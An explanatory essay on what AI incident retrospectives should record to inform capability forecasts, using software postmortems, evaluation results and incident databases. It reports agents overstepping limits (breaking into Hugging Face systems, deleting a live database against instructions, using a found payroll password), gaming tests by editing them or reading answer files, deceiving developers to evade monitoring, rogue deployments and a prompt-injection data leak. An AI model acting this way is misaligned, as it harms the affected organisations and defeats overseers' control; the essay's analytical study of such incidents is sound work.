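# What an AI incident retrospective must contain to inform capability forecasts

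## Incident retrospectives, capability forecasts and the claims that link them

An AI incident retrospective is a written account of how an AI system caused harm or came close to it, why it happened, and what will change. Software engineers call this a postmortem. The writer may be the system's developer, an outside evaluator or the victim. For example, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is a developer's account of how its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an internal cybersecurity test that July. Most authors write retrospectives to fix a fault or to warn other defenders. Forecasters use them as evidence of what AI systems can already do, and therefore of what they may do next.

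A capability forecast is a dated, checkable probability or estimate of what AI systems will be able to do. A hypothetical example of a well-formed question is: "Before 1 January 2028, will the UK AI Security Institute report that one AI model took over a simulated company network of at least 20 machines in 5 or more of 10 attempts, with no human help after the start and at most $500 of computing per attempt?" People who disagree about the probability today should still agree in 2028 on whether this happened.

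Forecasts made after an incident are usually looser. Cotra (2026), one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the most advanced agents would "likely" be able to set up a rogue deployment within six months. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, defines a rogue deployment in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR had already judged that agents inside AI companies that winter could plausibly start small rogue deployments, though not make them highly robust. Cotra had a covert and persistent one in mind, but did not put a number on "likely" or give a test of persistence. One reader thought the six months referred to an AI takeover, and Cotra later added an explanation.

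### Incidents, agents and tests

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares definitions of an AI incident, which differ on whether harm must have occurred. The OECD requires actual harm to people, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment. The AI Incident Database also includes near harm. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, covers some events that precede any harm, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The broader definitions are more useful for forecasting capabilities, because an agent that a bank clerk stops at the last step of a theft has shown nearly the same ability as one that completes it.

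An incident can also cause harm without revealing a new ability. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 public records of agent-related events and labels real harm separately from demonstrations that something is possible. In July 2025 a coding agent on Replit, a programming platform, reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data, with no documented harm to any customer. The deletion caused harm, but hardly anyone can have doubted beforehand that an agent with access to a database could delete it.

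*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) defines an agent as an AI system that accomplishes tasks by autonomously interacting with the world. Many current agents consist of a language model and a scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and the ability to act over many steps. A run is one attempt by one agent at one task, from start to finish. Safeguards are the filters, refusal training and monitoring meant to keep people from using a model harmfully and the model from acting harmfully. Evaluators sometimes switch safeguards off to measure what the model can do without them.

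Much of the evidence on hacking ability comes from capture-the-flag exercises. The evaluator hides a piece of data, the "flag", in a simulated network or a program, and the test-taker has to break in and hand over the flag as proof. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) is about one such exercise, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) set for the company's model Claude Mythos 5. The institute had left internet access on, and in some runs the model took actions that affected real people and organisations.

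### What incidents add to benchmark scores

Forecasters already have benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. A benchmark's designer decides beforehand on the task, the tools the AI system gets and what counts as success. Nobody decides these things beforehand for an incident outside the laboratory. Someone built the target to run a business, its defenders can notice and respond, and the AI system may do something that no test designer had thought to test for.

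Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with the InjecAgent benchmark, whose 1,054 test cases all plant an attacker's instruction in material that the agent reads. The registry holds 92 failures that involved no attacker, 87 of which did real harm. InjecAgent has no case resembling any of these 92. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states more generally that developers often discover unexpected capabilities and limitations only after a system is in use, and that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability.

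Raw incident data are poor evidence, however, partly because the incidents that become public are a skewed sample. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) notes that incident databases draw heavily on news stories, which favour cases that are novel, emotive or measurably harmful. Public incidents may also be a very small share of the total. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood*, relays an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected model behaviour, compared with the 487 records in the registry.

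Selection of this kind can change a statistic substantially. Of the 336 registry records in which a generative AI system itself acted, 81 (24%) involved real harm. The share rises to 31% without the largest single source, an independent research site, and to 40% without the ten largest. None of these percentages measures the risk of using an agent, because people seldom have a reason to publish a report when an agent did its job or a safeguard worked.

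Incidents also lack controls, so a difference in harm between more and less autonomous systems can come from differences in the sources of the records. In the same 336 records, harm appears in 8% of those about simple assistants and 54% of those about fully autonomous systems. Most of the assistant records are disclosures and demonstrations by researchers, which almost never involve a victim, while more than half of the records on autonomous systems come from attacks in the wild and spontaneous failures, which usually do. When Kumar and colleagues reweighted their full catalogue so that every level of autonomy had the same mix of sources, the shares were 42% for simple assistants and 45% for fully autonomous systems.

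The interests of those who write or contribute to a retrospective can also shape it. METR is unusually frank about the limits on its 2026 assessment. It let participating companies redact non-public information, or withdraw without public notice before they had approved any of that information for publication. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solid nor central, though it stands by its conclusions. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents. A developer may want to play an incident down for fear of liability, or may welcome readers learning how powerful its model is. OpenAI's account includes a forecast that many other models "will soon reach comparable capabilities". The forecast may well be right, but it gives no date and makes the problem look less specific to OpenAI.

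### Capability, propensity and opportunity

A harmful event requires capability, propensity and opportunity. Capability is what a system can do under stated conditions, whether or not it usually does it. Propensity is how often the system does something it can do, under stated conditions. Opportunity is what the set-up allowed, including the access and tools the system had and any restrictions that were missing.

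Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, put the difference between capability and propensity into mathematics. They treat a capability as a hidden quantity θ of which more is always better. The chance of success at a task of difficulty b is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where a sets how sharply the chance rises as θ passes b. At θ = b it is one half, and with a = 1 and θ two units above b it is 88%. A propensity behaves differently, because a system can have too much of it as well as too little. For this they multiply a rising curve by a falling one, so that success peaks inside a band and drops away on both sides. Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, $30 at even odds and $500 at one chance in a hundred. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so a timid system picks the first, a reckless one picks the last, and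 both miss the best option. Across six families of models they predicted behaviour better from capability and propensity together than from either alone. They also complain that existing tests of propensity often confuse it with capability, or with a trained refusal.

Incident investigators have drawn similar distinctions. METR sorts its evidence into means, motive and opportunity, where opportunity covers whether an attempt could succeed given the safeguards. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, AISI (2026) treats its test environment's weakness and the model's behaviour as separate causes, and holds that an environment must prevent harm however the model behaves.

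A hypothetical incident shows the problem with a report that doesn't separate the three. A freight company uses an AI agent to reconcile invoices. The agent finds a payroll password in a shared folder, logs in and alters records so that its figures match. The company publishes a notice headed "AI agent breaches payroll system". A forecaster reads it and raises an estimate of how well AI systems can hack.

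Suppose the company's logs cover 3,000 runs. The password lay in the folder during 300 of them. In 3 of those 300 the agent tried to use it, and in 1 of the 3 it got in and changed something. The chance of the event in a single run is then a product:

P(event) = P(opportunity) × P(attempt, given opportunity) × P(success, given attempt)
= 300/3,000 × 3/300 × 1/3 = 1/3,000

The middle factor is the propensity, and the last reflects how capable the agent was against this particular system. If the company deletes the password, this route closes even though the model has not changed. Another company that leaves such a password accessible in every run should expect ten events in 3,000 runs from the same model. The incident should barely change the forecaster's estimate for hacking, because the agent found the password in a folder it had permission to read and typed it in. The notice was accurate,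 but it moved the forecast in a direction that the facts do not support.

Even the 3 attempts in 300 need interpreting. The agent may have thought the password was one of its assigned tools, or it may have understood that payroll was off limits and gone ahead. *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?* discusses a destructive action with the same ambiguity. A simple filter that holds destructive actions for a person's approval should be enough if the model was confused, but a model that meant to subvert its instructions would find a way around it. A forecast of how often such events will recur depends on which explanation is right, and a description of the act alone is not enough to tell.

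### Existence, rate and trend claims

Forecasters take three sorts of claim from retrospectives, and each needs different facts behind it.

An existence claim is that a system did something at least once. One success is enough if the documentation establishes that it was real, that the AI system was responsible rather than a person working alongside it, and under what conditions it happened. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises a METR proposal that covers much of this: which models took part, under what conditions, which safeguards were on and how the agent's reasoning developed. METR also wants outside researchers to be able to run the models and reproduce the behaviour. Press coverage alone is weaker support. Kumar and colleagues require a verbatim quotation for each entry in their registry, and note that this proves only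 that a source made the claim.

A rate claim is a claim that a system does something in a given share of attempts. It needs a denominator, the number of runs or opportunities in which the event could have occurred. Anthropic supplies one for the AISI exercise: Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, about 21%. If the report had mentioned only the nine, a reader could not have known whether they were a fifth of all runs or one in several thousand. Internet access was on, and the cyber safeguards that Anthropic applies to its generally released models were off, so the 21% does not carry over to ordinary customers. The figure also covers unsanctioned actions in general, so it is not the rate of the most severe case, in which AISI reports that the model tried to slip malicious code into other people's software.

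A trend claim is a claim that an ability or a rate is changing from one model or period to the next. It needs at least two measurements made with the same tasks, tools, safeguards, amount of computing and detection effort. Incident counts almost never meet this standard. Suppose a developer reports two incidents in 1,000 customer runs of its spring model and ten in 10,000 customer runs of its autumn model. The count has risen fivefold, but the rate has halved, from 0.2% to 0.1%. Aviation has had the same problem for decades. NASA collects voluntary safety reports and, as Kumar and colleagues note, states that they cannot be used to estimate total frequency or a stable trend.

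Cotra's post makes a trend claim that is hard to check. It compares the Hugging Face attack with the cheating publicly known six months earlier, which typically involved single agents editing tests or reading answer files, and concludes that the attack feels more than halfway to an AI takeover. Cotra is careful to describe the jump as one in propensity, including scale, cooperation and deceptiveness. But the older cases came from different tasks and set-ups, so the comparison cannot separate a change in the models from a change in what their surroundings allowed.

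If an agent completes a task once without help, it has shown that it can do so under those conditions, and no number of later failures can disprove this. The success sets a lower bound on capability only for that model, with that scaffold and computing budget, against a similarly defended target. It does not show how reliable the agent is, because many unrecorded failures may have preceded it.

A failure does not set a corresponding ceiling on capability. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, having a capability, from performance, showing it. A system may have a capability but not show it because it refused, lacked a tool or ran out of budget, among other reasons. Ezell and colleagues note that agents do better with more computing at the time of the task, because they can reason for longer, search more widely or try again. A capable agent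 can also fail by chance. An agent that succeeds in 10% of independent attempts will fail a single trial 90% of the time, and it will fail twenty in a row about 12% of the time. Repeated failure in a serious, well-funded test is still evidence against an ability. But a retrospective that records only that an attack failed, without the budget, the tools or the number of tries, gives a forecaster very little information about what the system can do.

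## What to keep from the software postmortem

Writers of AI incident reports can borrow the format of the postmortems that software companies have long published. The best-known version comes from Google's site reliability engineers, who keep the company's services running. In *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter in their first book, they call for a record of the incident's impact, the response, the root causes and the follow-up actions to prevent a recurrence. Google's teams decide in advance which events require a postmortem, such as any loss of data or any failure of monitoring. This also helps forecasters, because writing up every event above a set threshold produces a less skewed sample than news coverage does.

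### The parts of a postmortem

Google's *Example Postmortem* fills in the template for an invented outage. Someone discovers a new Shakespeare sonnet, traffic to a Shakespeare search engine rises 88-fold, and the servers crash because of a hidden bug in how they handle words that don't appear in Shakespeare's known works.

| Part | In Google's example | What a forecaster gets from it |
|---|---|---|
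| Summary | Search was down for 66 minutes | The type of event, and so which forecasts it bears on |
| Impact | About 1.21 billion lost queries, no lost revenue | Scale |
| Timeline | A log of events, often minute by minute | Speed, and how long the system ran unattended |
| Detection | Monitoring alerted an engineer within a minute | The chance that similar cases went unseen |
| Contributing causes | A surge in traffic together with the hidden bug | The conditions that the event needed |
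| What limited the damage | By luck, a mailing list already had the sonnet's text | Whether the system's own limits, its defenders or luck stopped it |
| Actions with owners | Nine tasks, three of them finished | Whether the same event could still happen |

A timeline needs separate entries for when the activity began, when it achieved its effect and when a person noticed it. Suppose an AI agent starts probing a company's network at 02:00, reaches the customer records at 02:40 and goes unnoticed until 09:00. It took 40 minutes to reach the records and was unattended for seven hours. If a report gives only the seven hours, readers may conclude that the agent can carry out a seven-hour task, although it may have done nothing useful after 02:40.

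An incident's impact is a poor guide to a system's ability, because defences affect impact so strongly. The *Postmortem Culture* chapter in Google's follow-up workbook describes a real outage in which faulty automation erased the disks of thousands of servers around the world within minutes. Reinstalling the machines took two days, but users had only slightly slower service because Google had plenty of spare capacity elsewhere. A forecaster who looked only at the harm to users would have badly underestimated what the automation had done.

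How an incident was detected deserves more attention than most readers give it. If a customer reported the incident or an engineer found it by chance, the monitoring missed it and may have missed others. If later checks show that the monitoring catches one such event in four, three cases it caught suggest about twelve in all.

The actions affect forecasts of recurrence only if someone carries them out. According to the workbook, each action should therefore have an owner, a priority and a verifiable end state, such as an alert when more than a set percentage of machines goes out of service. Google had a similar incident three years after the disk-erasing outage, and the earlier fixes greatly reduced its extent. Added safeguards could likewise make AI incidents milder even as models become more capable.

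### The blameless rule

A blameless postmortem identifies what contributed to an incident without accusing any person or team of bad behaviour. Google's engineers assume that everyone involved meant well and did the right thing with the information they had. They trace the practice to healthcare and avionics, where mistakes can kill. Anthropic appealed to it in July 2026. Postmortems are blameless because people who expect punishment hide problems, and Google warns in its workbook that public shaming can lead them to cover up facts investigators need. Google also reasons that a company can't "fix" people but can fix the systems and processes they work with.

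Forecasters benefit from the rule because they need the same facts. But it can deprive them of some of those facts if a writer protects colleagues by leaving out what they did. Forecasters need to know whether an operator picked the target or approved the third step, since otherwise they may credit the AI system with that work. A writer can give the operator's role and the time of the decision without naming the operator.

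The presumption of good intentions shouldn't extend to the model. That presumption makes an engineer who misread an instruction more likely to explain the mistake honestly in an interview. But presuming that an AI agent such as the freight company's honestly misunderstood its instructions would settle the question of propensity without evidence.

The workbook's advice to drop dramatic descriptions and justify an event's severity with verifiable data suits AI reports well. A forecaster can use "the agent scanned 400 machines in 12 minutes" but learns little from "the agent showed alarming sophistication," which mostly describes the writer's reaction.

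### What a format built for prevention leaves out

Engineers write postmortems to prevent a recurrence, so they look for a part they can repair. Once they have fixed the leak in the search engine, its former behaviour hardly matters to them. A forecaster wants to know what else the component can do, how reliably it does it, and what its successor will do. The standard template doesn't ask for that information, and people rarely miss it with ordinary software, because upgrading a search server doesn't give it new skills.

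The template can also lead writers to misdescribe what an AI agent did. *The Postmortem Template With No Row for the Model's Inference*, an engineer's June 2026 blog post on tianpan.co, describes an agent that read the instructions for a stalled queue, decided that the symptoms matched a different problem and ran the recovery script for that one. The postmortem required a root cause, so the writer blamed the instructions, even though they were correct. The resulting actions, which included tightening the wording, did not address the agent's wrong diagnosis.

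The post proposes four extra fields: what the agent inferred, what it should have inferred, which signal it missed, and what change to its information or tools would have led it to the right answer. It also separates failures of the agent from failures of its tools, its data and its handover to people. For intermittent faults, it recommends aiming to reduce the measured failure rate, since no single repair will bring the rate to zero.

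These additions are sensible, and whether an agent reasoned badly or lacked a crucial fact matters for judging its capability. But they still serve to repair one agent in one setting. The post mentions a March 2026 outage at the software company Firetiger. According to the company's postmortem, its agent correctly diagnosed the problem and would have fixed it with the right tools. This is evidence that the agent can diagnose an outage correctly. Estimating how often it does so would also require its diagnoses in Firetiger's other incidents, including the wrong ones.

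The four fields also presuppose that the agent made a mistake. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) points out that the agents in the Hugging Face attack were pursuing their goals in ways a human colleague would not, more than they were making mistakes. A template for malfunctions has no obvious place to record an unwanted success, which is usually more informative to a forecaster than a malfunction. Hochstein also expects agents to become harder to predict as they improve. If so, an agent's past faults will be a weaker guide to the next model than a search engine's past faults are to its next version.

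### Root causes and interacting causes

Many postmortem writers look for a root cause, the underlying failing that led to the others. One common method is the Five Whys, which comes from Toyota. The investigator asks why the problem happened, then why that happened, and continues until the answer is something the organisation can change.

In *How Complex Systems Fail*, Cook rejects the idea that a disaster has a single cause. Hospitals, power stations and airlines have many layers of defence, so a disaster requires several small faults at once, each necessary but not sufficient alone. Picking one as "the" cause reflects a social need for something to blame. The engineer John Allspaw applies the argument to web outages in Kitchen Soap's *Each necessary, but only jointly sufficient* (2012). Explaining an outage as a single chain of events leaves out the surrounding circumstances and the connections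 between components, although such an account is easy to give and makes people confident that one repair will prevent the next failure.

Lorin Hochstein's *Labeling a root cause is predicting the future, poorly* (Surfing Complexity, 2025) argues that naming a root cause means predicting which factor is most likely to cause future incidents. Hochstein thinks nobody can make that prediction, and would rather have investigators list as many contributing factors as they can find. A companion post, *Not causal chains, but interactions and adaptations* (2025), adds that large systems are full of undiscovered faults, that the next incident will probably combine different ones, and that a repair can create a new harmful interaction.

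Defenders reply that good root cause analysis already allows for this. The UK Health and Safety Executive's guide, which Hochstein reviews in the companion post, says that adverse events have many causes and that investigators should rarely accept operator error as the only cause. Atlassian's *In defense of 5 whys*, from a company that sells incident-management software, says that the chain of whys may branch into a tree and must never end at a person. One reader answered Hochstein by describing an ordering fault that appeared only at the twice-yearly clock changes. The fault hardly mattered until the company expanded into more time zones and took more orders. Its growing importance was predictable from how often the conditions for it arose.

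Among the critics, Allspaw accepts that the Five Whys can start people thinking, and Surfing Complexity's *Making peace with "root cause" during anomaly response* (2020) accepts "root cause" as shorthand among engineers still working to resolve an outage.

The critics have the better case on how to describe an incident. An AI incident report should list every condition the event needed, including the model's behaviour, the access it had and the check that failed. But Hochstein goes too far in saying there is no way to know which factors will matter next. The freight company's exposed password was a fault in one company's folder, but the agent's readiness to use such a password carries over to every deployment of the model. A forecaster can rank the two by how widely each will recur. The company may reasonably rank them the other way round, because it can delete the password in a minute and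 can't retrain the model.

### What the VOID found about counting incidents

The Verica Open Incident Database (VOID) collects public reports of software failures, from brief status updates to long postmortems. Nash (2022), in *Rethinking Reliability*, put its size at almost 10,000 reports from 613 organisations. Despite its size, the VOID has the same selection problem as AI incident databases. Nolan (2021) noted at its launch, in *Gazing into the VOID*, that public reports are not necessarily unbiased or complete.

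InfoQ's *Analyzing Incident Data across Organizations* summarises the VOID's first findings, from 2021. As far as outsiders could see, organisations resolved 53% of the incidents within two hours. Only about a quarter of the reports named a root cause or used root cause analysis. *The Verica Open Incident Database*, published by the VOID, adds that the number of such reports did not keep pace with the collection as it expanded in 2022. Near misses were scarce, probably because they are harder to detect, don't trigger a company's formal incident process and can look bad in public. AI developers have the same reasons not to report an agent that someone stopped just in time.

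The best-known finding concerns mean time to resolve, the average time a company takes to repair a failure. Most incidents are short, but a few are so long that they dominate the average. Nash mentions a log update that took 116 hours, though no one was very worried about it. If a company had that incident and nine others of one hour each, its average would be 12.5 hours.

Average repair time is also bad at revealing change. Davidovič, in *Incident Metrics in SRE*, tested it by simulation at Google. As Nash describes the method, Davidovič repeatedly split real incidents into two halves, shortened every incident in one half and compared the averages. Nash's team did the same with about 7,000 incidents from nine or ten companies. In a third of the simulations, the average appeared to get worse even though the team had shortened the incidents. The team also found no meaningful relation between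 an incident's length and its severity.

Nash concludes that companies should stop using average incident duration and analyse their incidents in depth. Benninghoff agrees about the average but thinks durations are still worth measuring (*Measuring Incident Duration*, 2025). Benninghoff replaced the ordinary average with the geometric mean, which very long incidents distort much less, and simulated how many incidents a company would need to detect an improvement. With 100 incidents before the improvement and 100 after, a 10% reduction in duration was statistically significant only 9% of the time. Detecting it reliably took about 4,000 incidents before and 4,000 after, or 80 years of data for a company with 100 incidents a year. A 50% reduction was detected 97% of the time with only 100 before and 100 after. Pooling data from many organisations also works if they measure the same thing.

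Counts of AI incidents have the same weakness, and the numbers are usually far smaller. Suppose one type of incident produces an average of ten public reports a year, each independent of the others. Chance alone will typically move the yearly count by about three in either direction, so a rise from 8 to 13 is weak evidence that anything has changed. De Vesine and Luck, in *Incident Management Metrics That Matter*, also warn that raw counts and average recovery times create perverse incentives. An AI developer judged on its number of incidents has a reason to classify fewer events as incidents. A forecaster should look for large changes and ask for individual durations instead of an average. Tracking near misses alongside incidents, as Nash suggests, would also help.

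### Anthropic's postmortem of September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* is a very good postmortem, but a forecaster can learn little about capability from it. It describes three infrastructure faults that made the company's model, Claude, give worse answers in August and early September 2025. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. Another occasionally inserted out-of-place text, such as Thai characters in an English reply. The third came from a bug in a compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for chips, and could make Claude drop the most probable next word.

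An earlier notice, *Anthropic status* (2025), had said only that the longest-running fault affected "a small percentage" of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The postmortem replaced that phrase with figures for the misrouted requests:

| Share affected | Share of what |
|---|---|
| 0.8% | Sonnet 4 requests when the fault began on 5 August |
| 16% | Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August |
| About 30% | Users of the programming tool Claude Code, with at least one misrouted message |
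| 0.18% | Sonnet 4 requests through Amazon Bedrock, at the peak |
| Under 0.0004% | Requests through Google Cloud's Vertex AI |

These figures are compatible because they have different denominators. If each request independently had a 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, a user who made n requests would have a 1 − 0.992ⁿ chance of at least one error, which reaches 30% at about 45 requests. The actual errors were not independent, since a user who had reached the wrong server was likely to return to it, and the error rate rose sharply at the end of August. But the calculation shows why a report on an AI agent should specify whether a percentage refers to actions, runs or users. The postmortem doesn't give these percentages for the other two faults.

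It also illustrates the argument that incidents arise from interacting causes. The misrouting stayed small until a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers greatly increased it. A workaround from December 2024 hid the compiler bug until August, when engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the root cause. Anthropic still found and fixed specific faults, as defenders of root cause analysis would expect.

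Anthropic is candid about detection. Users began complaining in early August, but the company opened its investigation only late in the month. Its tests missed the problem, and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations where it occurred. The company also says it could not reproduce the compiler bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change for that model as a precaution. It commits to more sensitive tests and to running them continuously on the live service.

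None of this establishes what Claude can do. The postmortem does not report how many tasks Claude failed because of the faults, or how it performed on the same tasks before and after the repairs. Its closest evidence is the remark that the tests missed the problem partly because Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes". Recovering from mistakes is important for an agent that works over many steps, but Anthropic gives no rate for it. The company was answering customers who wanted to know what had gone wrong and whether it had lowered quality on purpose, which it denies.

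The faults matter to anyone who was measuring Claude at the time. On 31 August, Anthropic's own service could have sent up to about one in six of a benchmark's Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. A low score that day might have reflected the infrastructure more than the model, and a reader could not have told which from the model's name alone.

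## Recording the system: model, tools, safeguards and computing budget

A model's name identifies only part of the system involved in an incident. Ezell and colleagues recommend that an incident report give the exact version of the model and of the system built on it, settings such as how random the model's answers are, and each tool's version and access requirements. They also want developers to log every change to the model's training and scaffold, so that investigators can check whether a recent update caused the incident. A forecaster also needs to know how long the run took, how much it cost, and how many tokens (the words and parts of words that a model reads and writes) it used.

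Here is a completed record for the freight company's invoice agent, with invented details. The last column gives a different value for each field and how that value would affect a forecast.

| Field | Entry | If the value had been different |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Model M, version of 3 August 2026 | A version since replaced: the rate of password attempts may no longer hold |
| Release status | On general sale | Free to download: the maker could not withdraw existing copies, so expect repeats for longer |
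| Special training | None by the freight company | Extra training that rewarded only matching figures: expect fewer such events from ordinary copies |
| Scaffold | Vendor's standard agent software, plus 200 lines of company code for reading invoices | Company code that collects passwords: credit the programmer with that step |
| Tools and credentials | File reader, accounting software, a clerk's login; payroll password in a readable folder | No password within reach: breaking in would be real evidence of hacking ability |
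| Network access | Internal network only | Open internet: expect some harm to outsiders |
| Instructions | "Make the ledgers agree"; nothing about payroll | An explicit ban on touching payroll: raise the estimate of how often agents break rules |
| Safeguards | Vendor's refusal training and misuse filters on; no human approval of changes | Filters off: weaker evidence about the product on sale |
| Parallel agents | 1 | 50 agents sharing findings: evidence about teams, and little about a single agent |
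| Tokens | 1.8 million of a permitted 5 million | All 5 million: a larger budget might have taken the agent further |
| Running time | 35 minutes | Four days: a daily check by staff would probably have stopped it |
| Cost | $2 | $20,000: expect few repeats until prices fall |

### Version, release status and access

Two versions of a model can share a name but differ in ability. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that this Anthropic model took over a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI later received a newer checkpoint, a version saved at another point in development, which succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Ten attempts each are too few to measure the improvement, since two equally able versions would differ by three or more successes roughly one time in four.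 But the newer checkpoint also completed a second simulation, of an industrial site, which the earlier one had failed to complete.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) traces part of the public argument about Mythos Preview to confusion between versions that shared the name. Some commentators thought OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was just as good at hacking, which was about right for the early version, but the version Anthropic gave to its partners in April was much stronger.

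Release status affects who can repeat an incident, and when. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. The best open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that lag held, an incident in December with a newly released closed model would suggest that anyone could download a similarly capable model between April and July. AISI cautions that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will match the unusually large jumps that closed models made in April 2026. If the incident involved an open-weight model, there is no lag to estimate.

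A report should also give the agent's starting position. In AISI's simulated company network, the agent begins inside the network but, as The Decoder notes, without any passwords. A success there is weak evidence that the agent could have got in from outside. Even a careful evaluator can get the starting position wrong. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that a set-up error gave OpenAI's model a head start in a harder AISI test in November 2026. Instructions can also be faulty. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, a prompt error in some runs of the July exercise led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the permitted scope.

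### The computing budget

AISI's tests on a simulated company network, called The Last Ones, are the best public illustration of how much the computing budget matters. The network has about 20 machines in four separate sections. An attack takes 32 steps, from first looking around to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. The institute let successive models attack the network on their own and plotted the average number of steps completed against the tokens spent. The plot shows how much further a given model gets with more tokens, and how much further newer models get with the same number of tokens.

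AISI ran the most recent models ten times each with up to 100 million tokens. Several older models had 10 or 15 runs of up to 10 million tokens but only five of up to 100 million, and the oldest, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, were run only up to 10 million. Comparisons across generations are therefore most reliable at 10 million tokens. At 100 million tokens, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16, and Mythos Preview was still improving when the tokens ran out. The network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty for the agents.

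AISI and the security firm Irregular found the same pattern on shorter tasks. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, about 8% of the institute's tasks yielded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If S(B) is the success rate with a budget of B tokens, then

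S(B) = S(B₀) + k × log₂(B/B₀)

where B₀ is some starting budget and k is the gain per doubling. AISI's illustration is a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is a 25-fold increase, or about 4.6 doublings, so k is about 5.4 points. At 10 million tokens the same model would succeed about 17% or 18% of the time. The formula can't hold indefinitely, because success rates stop at 100%, and AISI notes that METR's results suggest such gains may not extend to all software tasks.

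Now suppose that a retrospective reports a successful break-in but no budget. The model could be the one just described, running on 50 million tokens, or a much stronger one that needs only 2 million for the same 30% chance of success. Because the chance is the same, a forecaster cannot tell from the success which model it was, yet the two would lead to very different forecasts. The stronger model can make 25 attempts with the tokens the weaker one needs for one, and it would probably succeed at much harder tasks if given 50 million.

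A report must also state how many agents ran, because running agents in parallel multiplies the computing budget. If 50 agents each have an independent 2% chance of success, there is a 64% chance that at least one will succeed. A report that described only the successful agent would make an unreliable system look reliable.

A retrospective should report tokens as well as cost in dollars, because prices vary widely between models. By AISI's estimates at advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, the last two being open-weight models. A $50 run could therefore mean about 59 million tokens or more than 4 billion. Cost still matters because it affects how many people can afford to repeat the attack. AISI describes a measure that Irregular proposed, cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided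 by the number of successes. Ten runs at $85 with three successes would come to $283 per success. A retrospective that gave only the cost of one successful run would understate that figure by 70%.

Newer models have gone well beyond The Last Ones. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly complete it, as The Decoder reports, so it can no longer separate the best models. AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the institute reported that both of the models in the title took over the network in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the budgets:

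| Model | Successes | Median time to solve | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The two Astra models had the same success rate but very different running times, so a report of success rates alone would show no difference between them. A company that takes a day to notice and expel an intruder would interrupt the typical GPT-6 Astra run but not the typical GPT-6.2 Astra run. The headline figures of five hours and $50 come from GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, but the median run took about three times as long and cost over three times as much. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found a similar efficiency gain one generation earlier. At the same assumed price per token, GPT-6 Astra's successful runs cost substantially less than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

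Budgets can also distort trends outside the laboratory. Epoch AI counted the serious software weaknesses that 21 notable organisations recorded after Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners. The count was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. Spending may explain part of the rise, because Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the search. Earlier models might have found many of the same weaknesses if someone had spent as much on running them. Without a record of the spending, a forecaster can't tell how much of the rise came from the new model.

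### Safeguards on and off

A success with safeguards off is good evidence of underlying ability. It is also directly relevant to forecasts about people who can run a model without safeguards, such as a developer's staff, someone who steals the model, or anyone who downloads an open-weight model and removes its refusal training. But it does not show what a customer could do with the released product. AISI turned off the cyber safeguards for Zero Energy and says the results do not reflect public use.

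When safeguards are on, a model that fails at a task may have refused rather than lacked the ability. If it succeeds, that is evidence that it has the ability and that the safeguards did not prevent its use. An incident with safeguards on should therefore raise a forecast of public misuse much more than the same incident with safeguards off.

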